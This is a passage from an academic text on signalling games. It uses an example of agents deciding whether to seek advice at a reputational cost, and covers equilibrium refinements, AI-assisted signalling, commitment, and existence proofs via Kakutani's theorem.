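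At λ = 8, a less able agent gets 7 in the equilibrium and would get 8 if working alone convinced the evaluator that she was able. Both types could gain from working alone, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither, and the evaluator may hold any belief after seeing it. This holds for every λ above 6.

D1, a stricter test that builds on the work of Cho and Kreps and of Banks and Sobel (1987), compares how easily each type would be tempted. If every belief that would make one type at least willing to deviate would make another type strictly better off, and the second type also gains under some further beliefs, the evaluator must rule out the first type. At λ = 8 able agents gain from working alone whenever m is above 0.625, while less able agents need m to be above 0.875. The evaluator must therefore be certain that an agent who works alone is able. Working alone is then worth 8 to an able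 agent, who gets only 5 by consulting, and the equilibrium fails. (The equilibrium in which nobody consults does survive D1 at λ = 8, since less able agents are the more easily tempted to consult.)

### Objections, and what learning can justify

D1 requires the evaluator to be certain that only able agents work alone, even if less able agents are only slightly less willing to do so. At λ = 8, this certainty would make less able agents want to work alone too, because 8 is more than 7, and the evaluator's belief would then be wrong.

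The intuitive criterion avoids this problem at λ = 4, but only if less able agents can still count on the 5 they get when everybody consults. They lose that 5 if all able agents start to work alone, because consulting then marks an agent as less able and is worth only 3. Less able agents would then rather work alone for 4. In the other equilibrium at λ = 4, two thirds of the less able consult, and able agents get 4 × 3/4 = 3. They also got 3 when everybody consulted, so they would have gained nothing by starting to work alone.

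A defender of D1 can answer that an equilibrium only has to withstand a deviation by one agent while everyone else behaves as before, and that how play continues afterwards is a separate question. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, give a more careful account of what a deviation communicates. They look for a group of types who would all gain from deviating, whatever the evaluator believed about which of them had deviated, while nobody outside the group would gain. At λ = 4 the able agents are such a group. At λ = 8 no such group exists. The able agents alone do not qualify, because the less able would also gain if the evaluator's belief were 1. The two types together do not qualify, because neither would gain if the belief were 0. Eső and Schummer show that in what they call monotonic signalling games, their test selects the same outcome as D1, the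 least-cost separating equilibrium. The consultation example has no separating equilibrium at λ = 8, so their argument does not support D1 there.

Even where a separating equilibrium exists, it can be a poor prediction. In Spence's model, workers produce 1 or 2, and y units of education cost them y or y/2 respectively. Suppose that 99% of them are the more productive kind. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.99. A worker who got 0.015 units and convinced employers that she was productive would earn 2. After paying for the education, a productive worker would keep 1.9925 and be better off, but a less productive one would keep 1.985 and be worse off. The intuitive criterion therefore removes the equilibrium without education. It leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least education, in which productive workers get one unit and keep 1.5 while the others earn 1. Everyone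 is worse off than without education, which serves only to identify the 1% of workers who are less productive.

Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, address this kind of problem by letting a pool of similar types deviate together. Their test is somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion, and they designed it to avoid selecting separating equilibria when separation makes no sense.

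A more basic objection is that an unexpected action may not be a message. Rasmusen suggests building the model so that no action is unexpected. In his example, nobody applies to a doctoral programme in economics because the university would assume that any applicant was one of the 90% of students who would hate it. He proposes adding a few students who love economics and also enjoy writing applications. They always apply, so the university learns that applicants are worth admitting. This eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody applies, which the intuitive criterion also rules out.

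The same remedy can have the opposite effect in the consultation example. Suppose that 1% of agents of each type have no adviser available and must work alone. If everyone else consults, an agent who works alone is able with probability 1/2, and no agent with an adviser wants to work alone. This is an equilibrium at every λ, and neither the intuitive criterion nor D1 can remove it, because no action is off path. The case for D1 is therefore stronger when people take unexpected actions on purpose than when they take them by accident.

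The restrictions of Cho and Kreps and of Banks and Sobel are connected to accidents. *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games* (Cho and Sobel 1990) studies a class of games in which a variant of universally divine equilibrium, a concept close to D1, almost always coincides with strategic stability. Roughly, strategic stability requires a prediction to survive every pattern of small trembles, whereas sequential equilibrium requires it to survive only one. The equilibrium in which everybody consults fails the stricter test. If able agents fail to consult by accident ten times as often as less able ones, the evaluator believes with probability 10/11 that an agent who did not consult is able. At both λ = 4 and λ = 8, that belief is high enough to make able agents work alone on purpose. This connection answers the objection only for someone who has no idea which trembles to expect.

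Fudenberg and He model a population of senders and receivers who learn from experience how others behave. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) uses this model to justify limits on what receivers believe after rare signals. Newcomers experiment, and the types better suited to a signal experiment with it more. In the beer-quiche game, surly men try beer at least as often as wimps do, so a bully with enough experience should think a beer drinker at least as likely to be surly as the average man. That probability is at least 0.9, so he does not fight, and the equilibrium in which everybody eats quiche fails. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) rules out the same equilibrium with a concept that also applies beyond signalling games.

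In the consultation example, able agents have less to lose by working alone and should try it more often, so the evaluator's belief after "did not consult" should be at least 1/2. This does not rule out the equilibrium at λ = 4 in which everybody consults, because that equilibrium holds with any belief up to 0.75. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) goes further by assuming that people also know one another's payoffs and rule out behaviour that could never be worthwhile. Every long-run outcome of patient learning in that model passes the intuitive criterion, so everybody consulting is not a long-run outcome at λ = 4.

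At λ = 8 the answer remains open. According to *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, the equilibria that learning cannot exclude in this way include all of Banks and Sobel's divine equilibria. Divine equilibrium is a milder relative of D1. In the consultation example, it requires only that the evaluator not consider an agent who works alone less likely than average to be able. The equilibrium in which everybody consults meets this condition at λ = 8, for instance with m = 0.6. But the theorem guaranteeing that learning can lead to an equilibrium covers only universally divine equilibria, and this is not one of them. Learning therefore supports the intuitive criterion well, but has not yet been shown to support D1 to the same degree.

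### When AI assistance lets pooling survive D1

In standard signalling models, D1 removes pooling because an able person can always do slightly better than the rest with less extra effort than a less able person would need. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows how AI assistance can change this. Applicants submit written work, and a receiver sees its quality but not how they produced it. They can write it themselves or pay for AI, which saves both types effort but saves the less able more.

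Suppose, for example, that 80% of applicants are able. An applicant values the receiver's assessment at 100 times the probability he assigns to her being able. Writing by hand costs an able applicant 2 per unit of quality and a less able one 3. An AI subscription costs 50, with no charge for use, but a subscriber still has to edit, which costs 0.5 per unit if she is able and 1 if she is not.

Suppose first that there is no AI and that everybody submits 25 units and receives an assessment worth 80. Submitting one more unit would lower an able applicant's payoff by 2 and a less able applicant's by 3. An able applicant would therefore do it for a smaller improvement in her assessment, so D1 requires the receiver to attribute the extra unit to an able applicant. She would gain 20 from the better assessment and lose only 2 from the extra unit, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

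With AI available, a less able applicant spends 75 to produce 25 units whether she subscribes or writes by hand, and subscribing is cheaper for her beyond that point. An able applicant still writes by hand, for 50. One more unit would cost the less able applicant only 1, for editing, but would cost the able applicant 2. Under D1 the receiver must therefore attribute slightly better work to a less able applicant, so nobody wants to submit it. Submitting slightly less doesn't help either, because it saves a less able applicant 3 per unit and an able one only 2, so the receiver must again infer that the applicant is less able.

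An able applicant can distinguish herself only with more than 50 units. At that level she would subscribe too, and her total cost would exceed 75. She would spend over 25 more to raise her assessment by 20, so she stays with the others. Less able applicants are also content, since they pay 75 for an assessment worth 80. Likewise, Vaccari's general condition for pooling requires that the less able be willing to pay for the common level of quality, and that standing out cost the able at least as much as they gain from it.

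A separating equilibrium also survives D1 at these prices, but proving ability in it takes 50 units, compared with 33⅓ when everybody writes by hand. Both types prefer pooling, which leaves able applicants with 30 instead of 25 and less able ones with 5 instead of 0. Vaccari assumes that applicants end up in the equilibrium they prefer, so the prediction of pooling depends on this assumption as well as on D1.

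If the subscription costs 60, less able applicants start to use AI at 30 units, which cost them 90. They cannot all do this, because the assessment would then be worth only 80. About 44% of them do, which raises the assessment to 90 and leaves them indifferent, while the rest submit only the basic work and reveal their type. This is the only outcome that survives D1. The separating equilibrium does not survive because it requires 40 units, and an able applicant could cut her work to 30 and still convince the receiver that she is able. The receiver would believe her because an able applicant is more easily tempted to make that cut than a less able one.

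Vaccari also lets applicants supply evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, where able applicants have a larger cost advantage. The two types can then pool only if everybody already does as much of the trial as the receiver allows, because any further supervised work would show that the applicant is able. If the receiver allows a trial long enough to cost a less able applicant the full 100, the two types always separate.

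## How does equilibrium balance a gain in quality against a loss of reputation?

An agent who consults improves her work but may give up some reputation. In units of quality, she gives up

λ × [μ(work alone) − μ(consult)].

We call this the reputational loss from consulting. She consults if her quality gain is larger than this loss, works alone if it is smaller, and is indifferent if the two are equal.

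Both types lose the same amount of reputation by consulting, because the evaluator sees the action but not the agent's type. Less able agents gain 3 from consulting and able agents gain only 1, so whenever an able agent is willing to consult, every less able agent strictly prefers to. Chandrasekhar and colleagues use the same argument in a model where the value of advice varies between people. People of both types ask if advice is worth more to them than a common cutoff, which equals the loss of reputation from asking plus any shame, a dislike of dealing with an adviser who thinks poorly of them. Since less able people tend to need advice more, not asking is always a sign of ability.

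### The solution for every reputation weight

Able agents never consult unless all the less able do, which leaves five possible patterns of behaviour. In the table, b is the share of able agents who consult and c is the share of less able agents who do. The last column counts only equilibria that survive both the intuitive criterion and D1.

| Who consults | Belief after consulting | Belief after working alone | Reputational price | Equilibrium if λ is |
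|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1/2 | at most 1 (off path) | at most λ/2 | 2 or less |
| All the less able and a share b of the able | b/(1 + b) | 1 | λ/(1 + b) | between 1 and 2 |
| Only the less able, all of them | 0 | 1 | λ | from 1 to 3 |
| Only the less able, a share c of them | 0 | 1/(2 − c) | λ/(2 − c) | between 3 and 6 |
| Nobody | 0 (off path) | 1/2 | λ/2 | 6 or more |

When λ is below 1, the loss of reputation from consulting is worth less than 1, because beliefs can differ by at most 1. Everyone therefore consults, and this conclusion needs no refinement. Everyone consulting remains an equilibrium up to λ = 2, because working alone could at best raise the evaluator's belief from 1/2 to 1, and that increase is worth λ/2, which is no more than the able agents' gain from consulting. Above λ = 2, it is an equilibrium only if the evaluator would think too little of someone who worked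 alone, and the refinements rule out such beliefs.

If every less able agent consults and no able agent does, each action reveals the agent's type, so consulting lowers the agent's reputational payoff by the full λ. Able agents then choose not to consult if λ is at least 1, and less able agents choose to consult if λ is at most 3.

Once λ exceeds 3, some of the less able must work alone. The price has to equal their gain for them to be willing to do either, so

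λ/(2 − c) = 3, which gives c = 2 − λ/3.

The share who consult falls steadily from 1 at λ = 3 to 0 at λ = 6. When λ is 6 or more, everyone works alone, so the public's belief about an agent who does so stays at 1/2, which is worth at least 3 to her. Under D1, the public attributes an unexpected consultation to a less able agent, so consulting would bring an agent 3 and no reputation.

In other models, too, some agents forgo help to protect their reputations. Levy, in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that some career-minded decision-makers consult no advisers even though advice is free. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024), low-ability experts in a one-shot setting can copy high-ability ones, so forgoing a decision aid does not separate the two.

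### Why the less able randomise at λ = 4

At λ = 4, no pure-strategy equilibrium survives the refinements. We have already ruled out the cases in which everyone consults, only the less able consult, or nobody does. The remaining case, in which only the able consult, also fails because a less able agent could gain both quality and reputation by consulting.

So the less able must be indifferent between consulting and working alone. This gives the same mixture as before, with a belief of 3/4 that an agent who works alone is able. Out of 600 agents, all 300 able ones and 100 of the less able work alone, while the other 200 consult.

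This share is self-correcting because each less able agent who works alone lowers the public's belief that those who work alone are able. If 250 less able agents consulted, that belief would be 300/350, which is worth about 3.4, and some of the 250 would do better working alone. If only 150 consulted, the belief would be 300/450, worth about 2.7, and some of the less able agents working alone would do better to consult. For much the same reason, low-skill workers in Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) sometimes override an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. If they always followed it, every override would be proof of skill, so they would all want to override it.

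In many games a player randomises in a way that keeps an opponent indifferent. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a reputation game in which a "sane" player sometimes imitates types that always prey on a rival. After a predatory signal, the rival believes it faces the sane type with probability 1/2, which makes staying and leaving equally good. The evaluator in the consultation example has no such choice. Instead, the less able as a group behave in a way that keeps each of them indifferent, through its effect on the evaluator's belief.

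### Three equilibria at λ = 1.5

Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, the first three patterns in the table are all equilibria. At λ = 1.5 they give the following results.

| Who consults | Reputational price | Payoff of an able agent | Payoff of a less able agent | Average quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the less able | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The less able and half of the able | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
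| Everyone | at most 0.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2 |

In the middle case, 150 able and 300 less able agents consult, so the public believes with probability 1/3 that an agent who consults is able. For an agent who works alone, that probability is 1, because only able agents do so. Consulting therefore lowers an able agent's reputation by 2/3. This loss is worth 1, which exactly offsets the agent's gain in quality.

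Several equilibria are possible here because consulting damages an able agent's reputation less when more of the other able agents consult. If 60% of them consulted instead of half, the reputational loss from consulting would fall to about 0.94 and the rest would want to consult too. If only 40% did, the loss would rise to about 1.07 and they would all want to stop. The middle equilibrium is therefore unstable, unlike the mixture at λ = 4, where agents' responses would reverse such a change.

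Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that a temporary intervention could move a community to an equilibrium where people ask freely and asking reveals little. In the consultation example at λ = 1.5, a bonus of more than 0.5 for each consultation would do this by raising an able agent's gain above 1.5, the largest possible loss from a damaged reputation. Everyone would then consult, and they could continue after the bonus ended. At λ = 4, the bonus would have to exceed 3 to guarantee the same result, and it would have to be permanent, because without it the equilibrium in which everyone consults would again fail the intuitive criterion.

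### Other priors and quality gains

The same reasoning works for any prior p and any quality gains g(H) and g(L), as long as both are positive and the less able gain more. After the refinements, the conditions are:

- Everyone consults: λ is at most g(H)/(1 − p).
- The less able consult and the able do not: λ is between g(H) and g(L).
- The able work alone and the less able randomise: λ is between g(L) and g(L)/p.
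- Nobody consults: λ is at least g(L)/p.

For the less able to randomise, the belief after working alone must be g(L)/λ. That belief is 1 if none of them works alone and p if they all do, so g(L)/λ has to lie between p and 1. Solving for the share of the less able who work alone gives

p × (λ − g(L)) / [(1 − p) × g(L)],

which is one third in the example at λ = 4. The able agents' own gain does not appear in this formula. (There is also an equilibrium in which the able randomise and all the less able consult, if λ is between g(H) and g(H)/(1 − p).)

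The less able have more reason to hide among the able when the prior is high. If consulting improves quality by 1 for the able and 3 for the less able, the less able stop consulting altogether at λ = 30 when one agent in ten is able, but at about λ = 3.3 when nine in ten are. In the second population, the equilibrium in which everyone consults also survives the refinements up to λ = 10, so two opposite equilibria are possible at λ = 5. If everyone consults, working alone raises the evaluator's belief only from 0.9 to 1, which is worth 0.5, less than even an able agent's gain from consulting. If nobody consults, consulting lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0, a loss of 4.5, which is more than even a less able agent's gain. The average quality gain is 1.2 if everyone consults and 0 if nobody does.

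### What the lost quality buys

In the running example, the average quality gain is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 when everyone consults and 3/2 = 1.5 when only the less able do. At λ = 4, the average gain is 1, because a third of all agents consult and each gains 3. When λ is 6 or higher, it is 0.

Agents forgo this quality to protect their reputations, yet on average their reputations are no better for it. At λ = 4, the evaluator holds a belief of 0 about the 200 agents who consult and a belief of 3/4 about the 400 who do not. The average is

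(200 × 0 + 400 × 3/4) / 600 = 1/2,

the same as the prior. This is true of any strategy. A share p × h(a) + (1 − p) × l(a) of agents take action a, and multiplying this share by the belief after a leaves p × h(a), the able agents who take it. Every able agent takes some action, so adding up over all actions gives p.

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, call reputation a positional good because one person's better image comes at the expense of others' images. If the payoff from reputation is λμ, agents receive an average of λp from it whatever they do. Their average total payoff is the average quality gain plus λp, so all the quality they give up is a loss.

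The loss differs between the two types. The next table compares each type's equilibrium payoff with what it would get if everyone consulted and the belief stayed at 1/2.

| λ | Average quality gain in equilibrium | Able agent: equilibrium, everyone consulting | Less able agent: equilibrium, everyone consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5, 2.25 | 3, 4.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3, 3.5 | 3, 5.5 |
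| 8 | 0 | 4, 5 | 4, 7 |

Able agents benefit from being able to stand out only if λ is between 2 and 4. Above 4, so many less able agents work alone that both types would be better off if everyone consulted. When λ is between 3 and 6, the less able agents who imitate the able ones gain nothing, because they get exactly 3, as they would if the evaluator knew their type and they all consulted. Their imitation only reduces the able agents' payoff from λ to 3.

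### An agent who can commit

Suppose an agent publicly commits to a strategy before she learns her type. The evaluator then bases his inference on that strategy. Her expected reputation is 1/2 whatever strategy she announces, so her choice affects only the expected quality gain, and she does best to consult always. At λ = 4 her expected payoff is 2 + 2 = 4, compared with 3 in the equilibrium without commitment. At λ = 8 it is 6, compared with 4.

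Without commitment, the agent chooses after learning her type, and each type tries to improve the evaluator's belief about herself. One type's gain in reputation is the other's loss, but the agent takes both into account only if she does not yet know her type. A promise made after she learns her type would not help in the same way, because the evaluator could treat it as a sign of her type.

In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2023) study this kind of commitment in general and mention institutions, contracts and algorithms as possible sources. An office rule requiring a second opinion on every piece of work would have the same effect. At λ = 4, able agents would lose nothing under the rule, and the less able would each gain 2.

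### When the reputation payoff is not linear

The average belief always equals the prior, but the average payoff from beliefs is constant only if the payoff is linear. Suppose a belief of μ is worth 4μ² instead of 4μ, so that near-certainty of ability is especially valuable. If everyone consults, the average payoff is 2 + 4 × 1/4 = 3. If only the less able consult, it is 1.5 + 4 × 1/2 = 3.5. An agent who could commit would now rather reveal her type than always consult.

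The opposite happens if a belief of μ is worth 4√μ, so that avoiding a very bad reputation matters most. The less able are then indifferent when the belief after working alone is 9/16, and only 22% of them consult. The average payoff is 3, compared with 4.83 if everyone consulted. Most of the difference is lost quality, but 0.16 of it arises because a spread in beliefs now lowers the average payoff from reputation. Bénabou and Tirole treat the linear case as a benchmark and cite a field experiment by Butera and colleagues (2022) that estimated concave image payoffs. Concavity can also distort the content of advice. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), experts leave out relevant conditions if their payoff is concave enough in beliefs about their competence.

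The payoff can also jump at some level of belief. In an example from Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, an organisation either remedies or dismisses each grievance, and outsiders see the decision but not the evidence. A remedy is worth 0 to the organisation. A dismissal is worth 1, minus a penalty of less than 1 if outsiders retaliate, so an organisation that decides case by case dismisses every grievance.

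Suppose that 60 of every 100 grievances are invalid, the penalty is 0.5, and outsiders retaliate unless a dismissed grievance is at least 80% likely to have been invalid. If the organisation dismisses every grievance, outsiders always retaliate and its average payoff is 0.5. If it commits to remedying 25 of the 40 valid grievances, 60 of its 75 dismissals are of invalid ones, which is just enough to prevent retaliation. Its average payoff then rises to 0.75. Commitment makes the organisation reveal more, unlike in the linear consultation example, where the agent reveals nothing under commitment.

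The result changes again if the organisation can also publish its findings. It would then admit that 25 of the grievances were valid, dismiss them anyway and accept the retaliation, which would give it an average payoff of 0.875.

Even when payoffs are linear in reputation, separating the types can raise the average payoff if they value reputation differently. Suppose able agents put a weight of 6 on reputation and less able agents a weight of 2. In the equilibrium where only the less able consult, able agents get 6 and less able agents get 3, an average of 4.5. If everyone consults, both types get 4. The average is higher with separation because reputation shifts to the agents who value it more.

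### More types, and actions the public cannot see

The sharp boundaries at 1, 3 and 6 and the need for anyone to randomise both depend on there being only two types, each with one fixed quality gain. Suppose instead that the less able agents' gains are spread evenly between 2.9 and 3.1, and that each agent knows her own gain. At λ = 4, those who gain more than about 2.97 consult and the others work alone. About 65% of the less able consult, nearly the same share as before, but every agent now has a definite preference. The average-posterior property holds for any number of types. The evaluator's average estimate still equals the average ability in the population, so an agent with a linear payoff who could commit to a strategy would still choose the one with the highest expected quality.

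If the evaluator saw neither the consultation nor the quality of the work, no one would lose reputation by consulting, and everyone would consult at every λ. Chandrasekhar and colleagues give the example of a telephone hotline that lets farmers ask for advice without their neighbours' knowledge. Weitzner similarly considers showing the algorithm's forecast only to the worker, so that the manager cannot recognise an override. He doubts this is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will also want to see its forecasts.

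Even partial uncertainty about the agent's opportunities can restore consultation. In the model of Chandrasekhar and colleagues, people do not always have a decision to seek advice about, so those who stay silent may simply have had nothing to ask. Suppose that half of the agents of each type in the consultation example have no adviser, and the evaluator cannot tell which. If all 150 less able agents who have an adviser consult and no able agent does, 300 able and 150 less able agents work alone. The evaluator then believes that an agent who works alone is able with probability 2/3, which is worth only 2.67 to the agent at λ = 4. Less able agents who have an adviser therefore prefer to consult, and this is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

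## When is an equilibrium guaranteed with finitely many actions, and how is it found?

We found the equilibria in the consultation example by going through the possible patterns of behaviour. This becomes slow when there are many types and actions, and it finds nothing if the game has no equilibrium. But as we saw, an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many types and actions and each type's payoff is continuous in the public's belief.

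The proof involves finding a fixed point of the map that takes strategies to beliefs and beliefs to best replies. The main difficulty is that Bayes' rule is undefined when an action has zero probability.

### Why the posterior has no continuous value at zero

Rare mistakes can produce any belief after an action that nobody is expected to take. If half of all agents are able, and able agents take the action with probability ε while less able agents take it with probability kε, the public's belief that an agent who takes it is able is 1/(1 + k), however small ε is. As ε shrinks, the strategies for different values of k all approach the one in which nobody takes the action, but the beliefs still differ. The posterior therefore can't vary continuously with the strategy, whatever belief is chosen for the case where nobody takes the action.

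The jump in beliefs carries over to best replies. In the consultation example with λ = 4, when almost everybody consults, an able agent gains from working alone if doing so leads to a belief above 3/4. If k = 1/9, the belief is 0.9, so able agents should work alone. If k = 1, it is 1/2, so they should consult. The strategies with k = 1/9 and k = 1 are almost identical when ε is tiny, yet they have opposite best replies.

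The problem arises only when a signal has zero probability. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* proves that the payoff differences between actions vary continuously with the strategies as long as every signal has positive probability. The existence proof therefore starts with games in which every action has positive probability.

### The existence proof

If every type must take each of the n actions with probability at least ε, where ε is small and 0 < ε ≤ 1/n, then the total probability of any action is also at least ε. These forced mistakes are the trembles from earlier. They keep the denominator in Bayes' rule away from zero, so the posterior varies continuously with the strategy.

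The next step uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. It applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a region a set of points in that region, and it guarantees that some point belongs to its own set if three conditions hold. First, the region must be closed, bounded and convex, where "convex" means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Second, each assigned set must be non-empty and convex. Third, the rule must have a closed graph, which means that if points s₁, s₂, … approach s, and points r₁, r₂, … from their respective sets approach r, then r belongs to the set for s.

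Here the points are the permitted strategies. For each strategy s, compute the beliefs μ and let R(s) be the set of permitted strategies that are optimal for every type given those beliefs. When type t takes action a with probability r(a|t), her expected payoff is

the sum over all actions a of r(a|t) × u(t, a, μ(a)).

Kakutani's conditions hold. A permitted strategy gives each type a list of probabilities that are each at least ε and add up to 1, so the permitted strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set. The agent takes the beliefs as given, so her expected payoff is linear in her own probabilities. A best reply therefore exists, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. The graph of the best-reply correspondence is closed because beliefs vary continuously with the strategy and payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. If a reply r is worse than another reply to s,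 it is also worse against strategies close enough to s.

The theorem therefore gives a strategy that, apart from the forced mistakes, is a best reply to the beliefs it generates. Each type takes an action with probability above ε only if the action is optimal for her given those beliefs.

In the consultation example with λ = 4, this can be solved directly. Let able agents consult only by mistake, with probability ε, and let c be the share of less able agents who consult. Less able agents are indifferent when

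3 + 4 × ε/(ε + c) = 4 × (1 − ε)/(2 − ε − c).

The solution is c ≈ 69.5% for ε = 0.01 and c ≈ 67.0% for ε = 0.001. It approaches two thirds as the mistakes disappear.

In the general proof, ε also goes to zero. The strategies and beliefs all lie in closed, bounded sets, so some sequence of fixed points with shrinking ε has a limit in both strategies and beliefs. It remains to show that this limit is an equilibrium:

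- Suppose that some type takes action a with positive probability in the limit. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then positive there, so the limit of the posteriors is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the limiting strategy.
- Suppose that type t takes action a with positive probability in the limit. She must have taken it with probability above ε once ε was small enough, so it was optimal for her. Since payoffs are continuous in beliefs, it is still optimal in the limit.

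We need the limit of the beliefs as well as the strategies because the strategies alone may not determine what the evaluator would believe after an unexpected action. At λ = 4, the game with trembles has another fixed point, in which both types consult as often as the rules allow. Each type then works alone with probability ε, so the belief after working alone is 1/2 for every ε. In the limit nobody works alone, so Bayes' rule no longer determines this belief, but its limit is still 1/2. As we saw, this equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion, so the theorem does not guarantee a plausible equilibrium.

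One can also prove existence without trembles under the basic definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Because that definition permits any belief after an off-path action, one can apply Kakutani's theorem to strategies and beliefs together, assigning the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the belief when the action has probability zero and Bayes' rule is undefined. Including the whole interval makes the graph closed. The proof with trembles gives a stronger result because its beliefs are limits of beliefs derived from Bayes' rule, as sequential equilibrium requires.

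### What each assumption contributes

The agent must be free to randomise, because otherwise the set of strategies would consist of isolated points and would not be convex. At λ = 4, as we have seen, the only equilibrium that survives the refinements is mixed.

The proof requires a finite number of actions because it starts by requiring every action to have a probability of at least ε, which is impossible with infinitely many actions. It therefore doesn't cover a continuous choice, such as how many hours to spend on a task.

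Continuity in beliefs is the assumption most likely to fail in a reputation game, because rewards for reputation often have thresholds, as when a firm either promotes a worker or doesn't. If an evaluator chooses the reward and may randomise, however, continuity doesn't need to be assumed separately, because the agent's expected payoff varies smoothly with the evaluator's probabilities. The proof adds the evaluator as another player and applies Kakutani's theorem to both players' strategies. Every finite game of this ordinary kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) cites Giacomo Bonanno for this result.

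### A threshold reward with no equilibrium

Our earlier example of workers who might lose their jobs had no equilibrium when the evaluator's response followed a fixed rule. A simpler version shows which part of the proof fails. Half of all agents are able and are commitment types who never consult. The other half are less able and gain 3 from consulting. An agent receives a reward of 4 if the evaluator assigns a probability of at least 0.75 to the agent being able, and nothing otherwise.

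As before, if a share c of the less able consult, the belief after working alone is 1/(2 − c), which reaches 0.75 at c = 2/3.

| Share of the less able who consult | Belief after working alone | Reward for working alone | Best reply of the less able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | All consult |
| 60% | 0.71 | 0 | All consult |
| 66.7% (two thirds) | 0.75 | 4 | None consult |
| 80% | 0.83 | 4 | None consult |
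| 100% | 1.00 | 4 | None consult |

If at least two thirds of the less able consult, working alone gives a payoff of 4 and they should all work alone. If fewer do, working alone gives a payoff of 0 and they should all consult. No share of them consulting is a best reply to itself, so there is no equilibrium.

The graph of best replies is not closed, because the best reply is 100% for shares just below two thirds but 0% at two thirds. This jump comes from a discontinuity in the payoff, and trembles do not remove it. Trembles remove the discontinuity in Bayes' rule at zero probability, but here the probability of working alone is already positive because able agents always do so.

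Blurring the threshold slightly would restore equilibrium. Suppose the reward rises steadily from 0 at a belief of 0.71 to 4 at a belief of 0.75. At a belief of 0.74 the reward is 3, which makes the less able indifferent, and about 65% of them consult. As the slope gets steeper, the share who consult approaches two thirds, but the equilibrium reward remains 3.

### Letting the evaluator break the tie

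We can obtain the same reward of 3 without blurring the threshold if the evaluator decides who receives it, as in the example of the workers' jobs. Suppose he gains 1 by rewarding an able agent and loses 3 by rewarding a less able one. If he believes an agent is able with probability m, he expects m − 3(1 − m) = 4m − 3 from giving the reward, which is zero at m = 0.75. When two thirds of the less able consult, this is his belief about agents who work alone, so he is willing to reward three quarters of them. This keeps the less able indifferent between consulting and working alone.

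Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the less able gained 3.5 from consulting instead of 3, two thirds of them would still consult, because that share makes the evaluator indifferent. But he would reward seven eighths, instead of three quarters, of those who worked alone.

The repair follows an idea of Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*. Payoffs often jump because the model does not naturally settle what happens in a tie, such as how customers divide between two firms that charge the same price. Simon and Zame treat the rule for dividing the payoff as part of the solution instead of part of the game. A solution is a sharing rule together with strategies that are best replies under it, and they prove that one always exists in the class of games they study. As *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) restates the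 theorem, the modeller supplies a set of possible payoffs for every combination of actions. These sets must be non-empty, bounded, closed and convex, and the mapping from actions to sets must have a closed graph.

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes the construction in three steps, which we can copy in the threshold example. First, we close the graph of the payoff, so that both 0 and 4 count as possible rewards at a belief of 0.75. Then we fill in the gap, so that any reward from 0 to 4 is possible. Finally, we select a value that supports an equilibrium, here 3. The parallel is not exact, because Simon and Zame's payoffs jump when actions change and ours jump when a belief changes.

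Khan and colleagues question whether the selected value is legitimate. They object that the tie-breaking rule is an essential part of the rules in auctions and similar games, so changing it means analysing a different game. They also note that the selected rule can support equilibria in which players use strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. In the threshold example, the first objection applies if a statute entitles everyone at 0.75 to the reward, because a solution that rewards only three quarters of them does not describe behaviour under that statute. It does not apply if an employer awards a discretionary bonus, because the employer can treat equally promising candidates differently.

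The basic definition of equilibrium allows any belief after an unexpected action, so the same question did not arise when we filled the gap in Bayes' rule with every belief from 0 to 1. In the threshold game, however, the rules fix the reward at 0.75.

Khan and colleagues' own approach keeps the payoffs and widens the definition of a mixed strategy, which lets them prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. This doesn't help in the threshold example, because with two actions their mixed strategies are the ordinary ones. Their result also assumes that payoffs depend only on what players do, but ours depend on a belief about the agent.

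*Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (2002) shows that when players have private information, there may be no sharing rule, or way of breaking ties, that allows an equilibrium. An equilibrium does exist if players can also send messages that don't directly affect payoffs and that they have an incentive to make truthful. The 1990 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in every reputation game with payoffs that jump, although its idea works in the threshold example.

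### Finding an equilibrium by listing the possibilities

Kakutani's theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point. In a small game, one can list which actions each type might take with positive probability, solve the indifference conditions for each case, and check that nobody wants to deviate. With two types and two actions there are nine cases, because each type may take either action or mix the two. In the consultation example, the less able always have more to gain by consulting, which leaves five.

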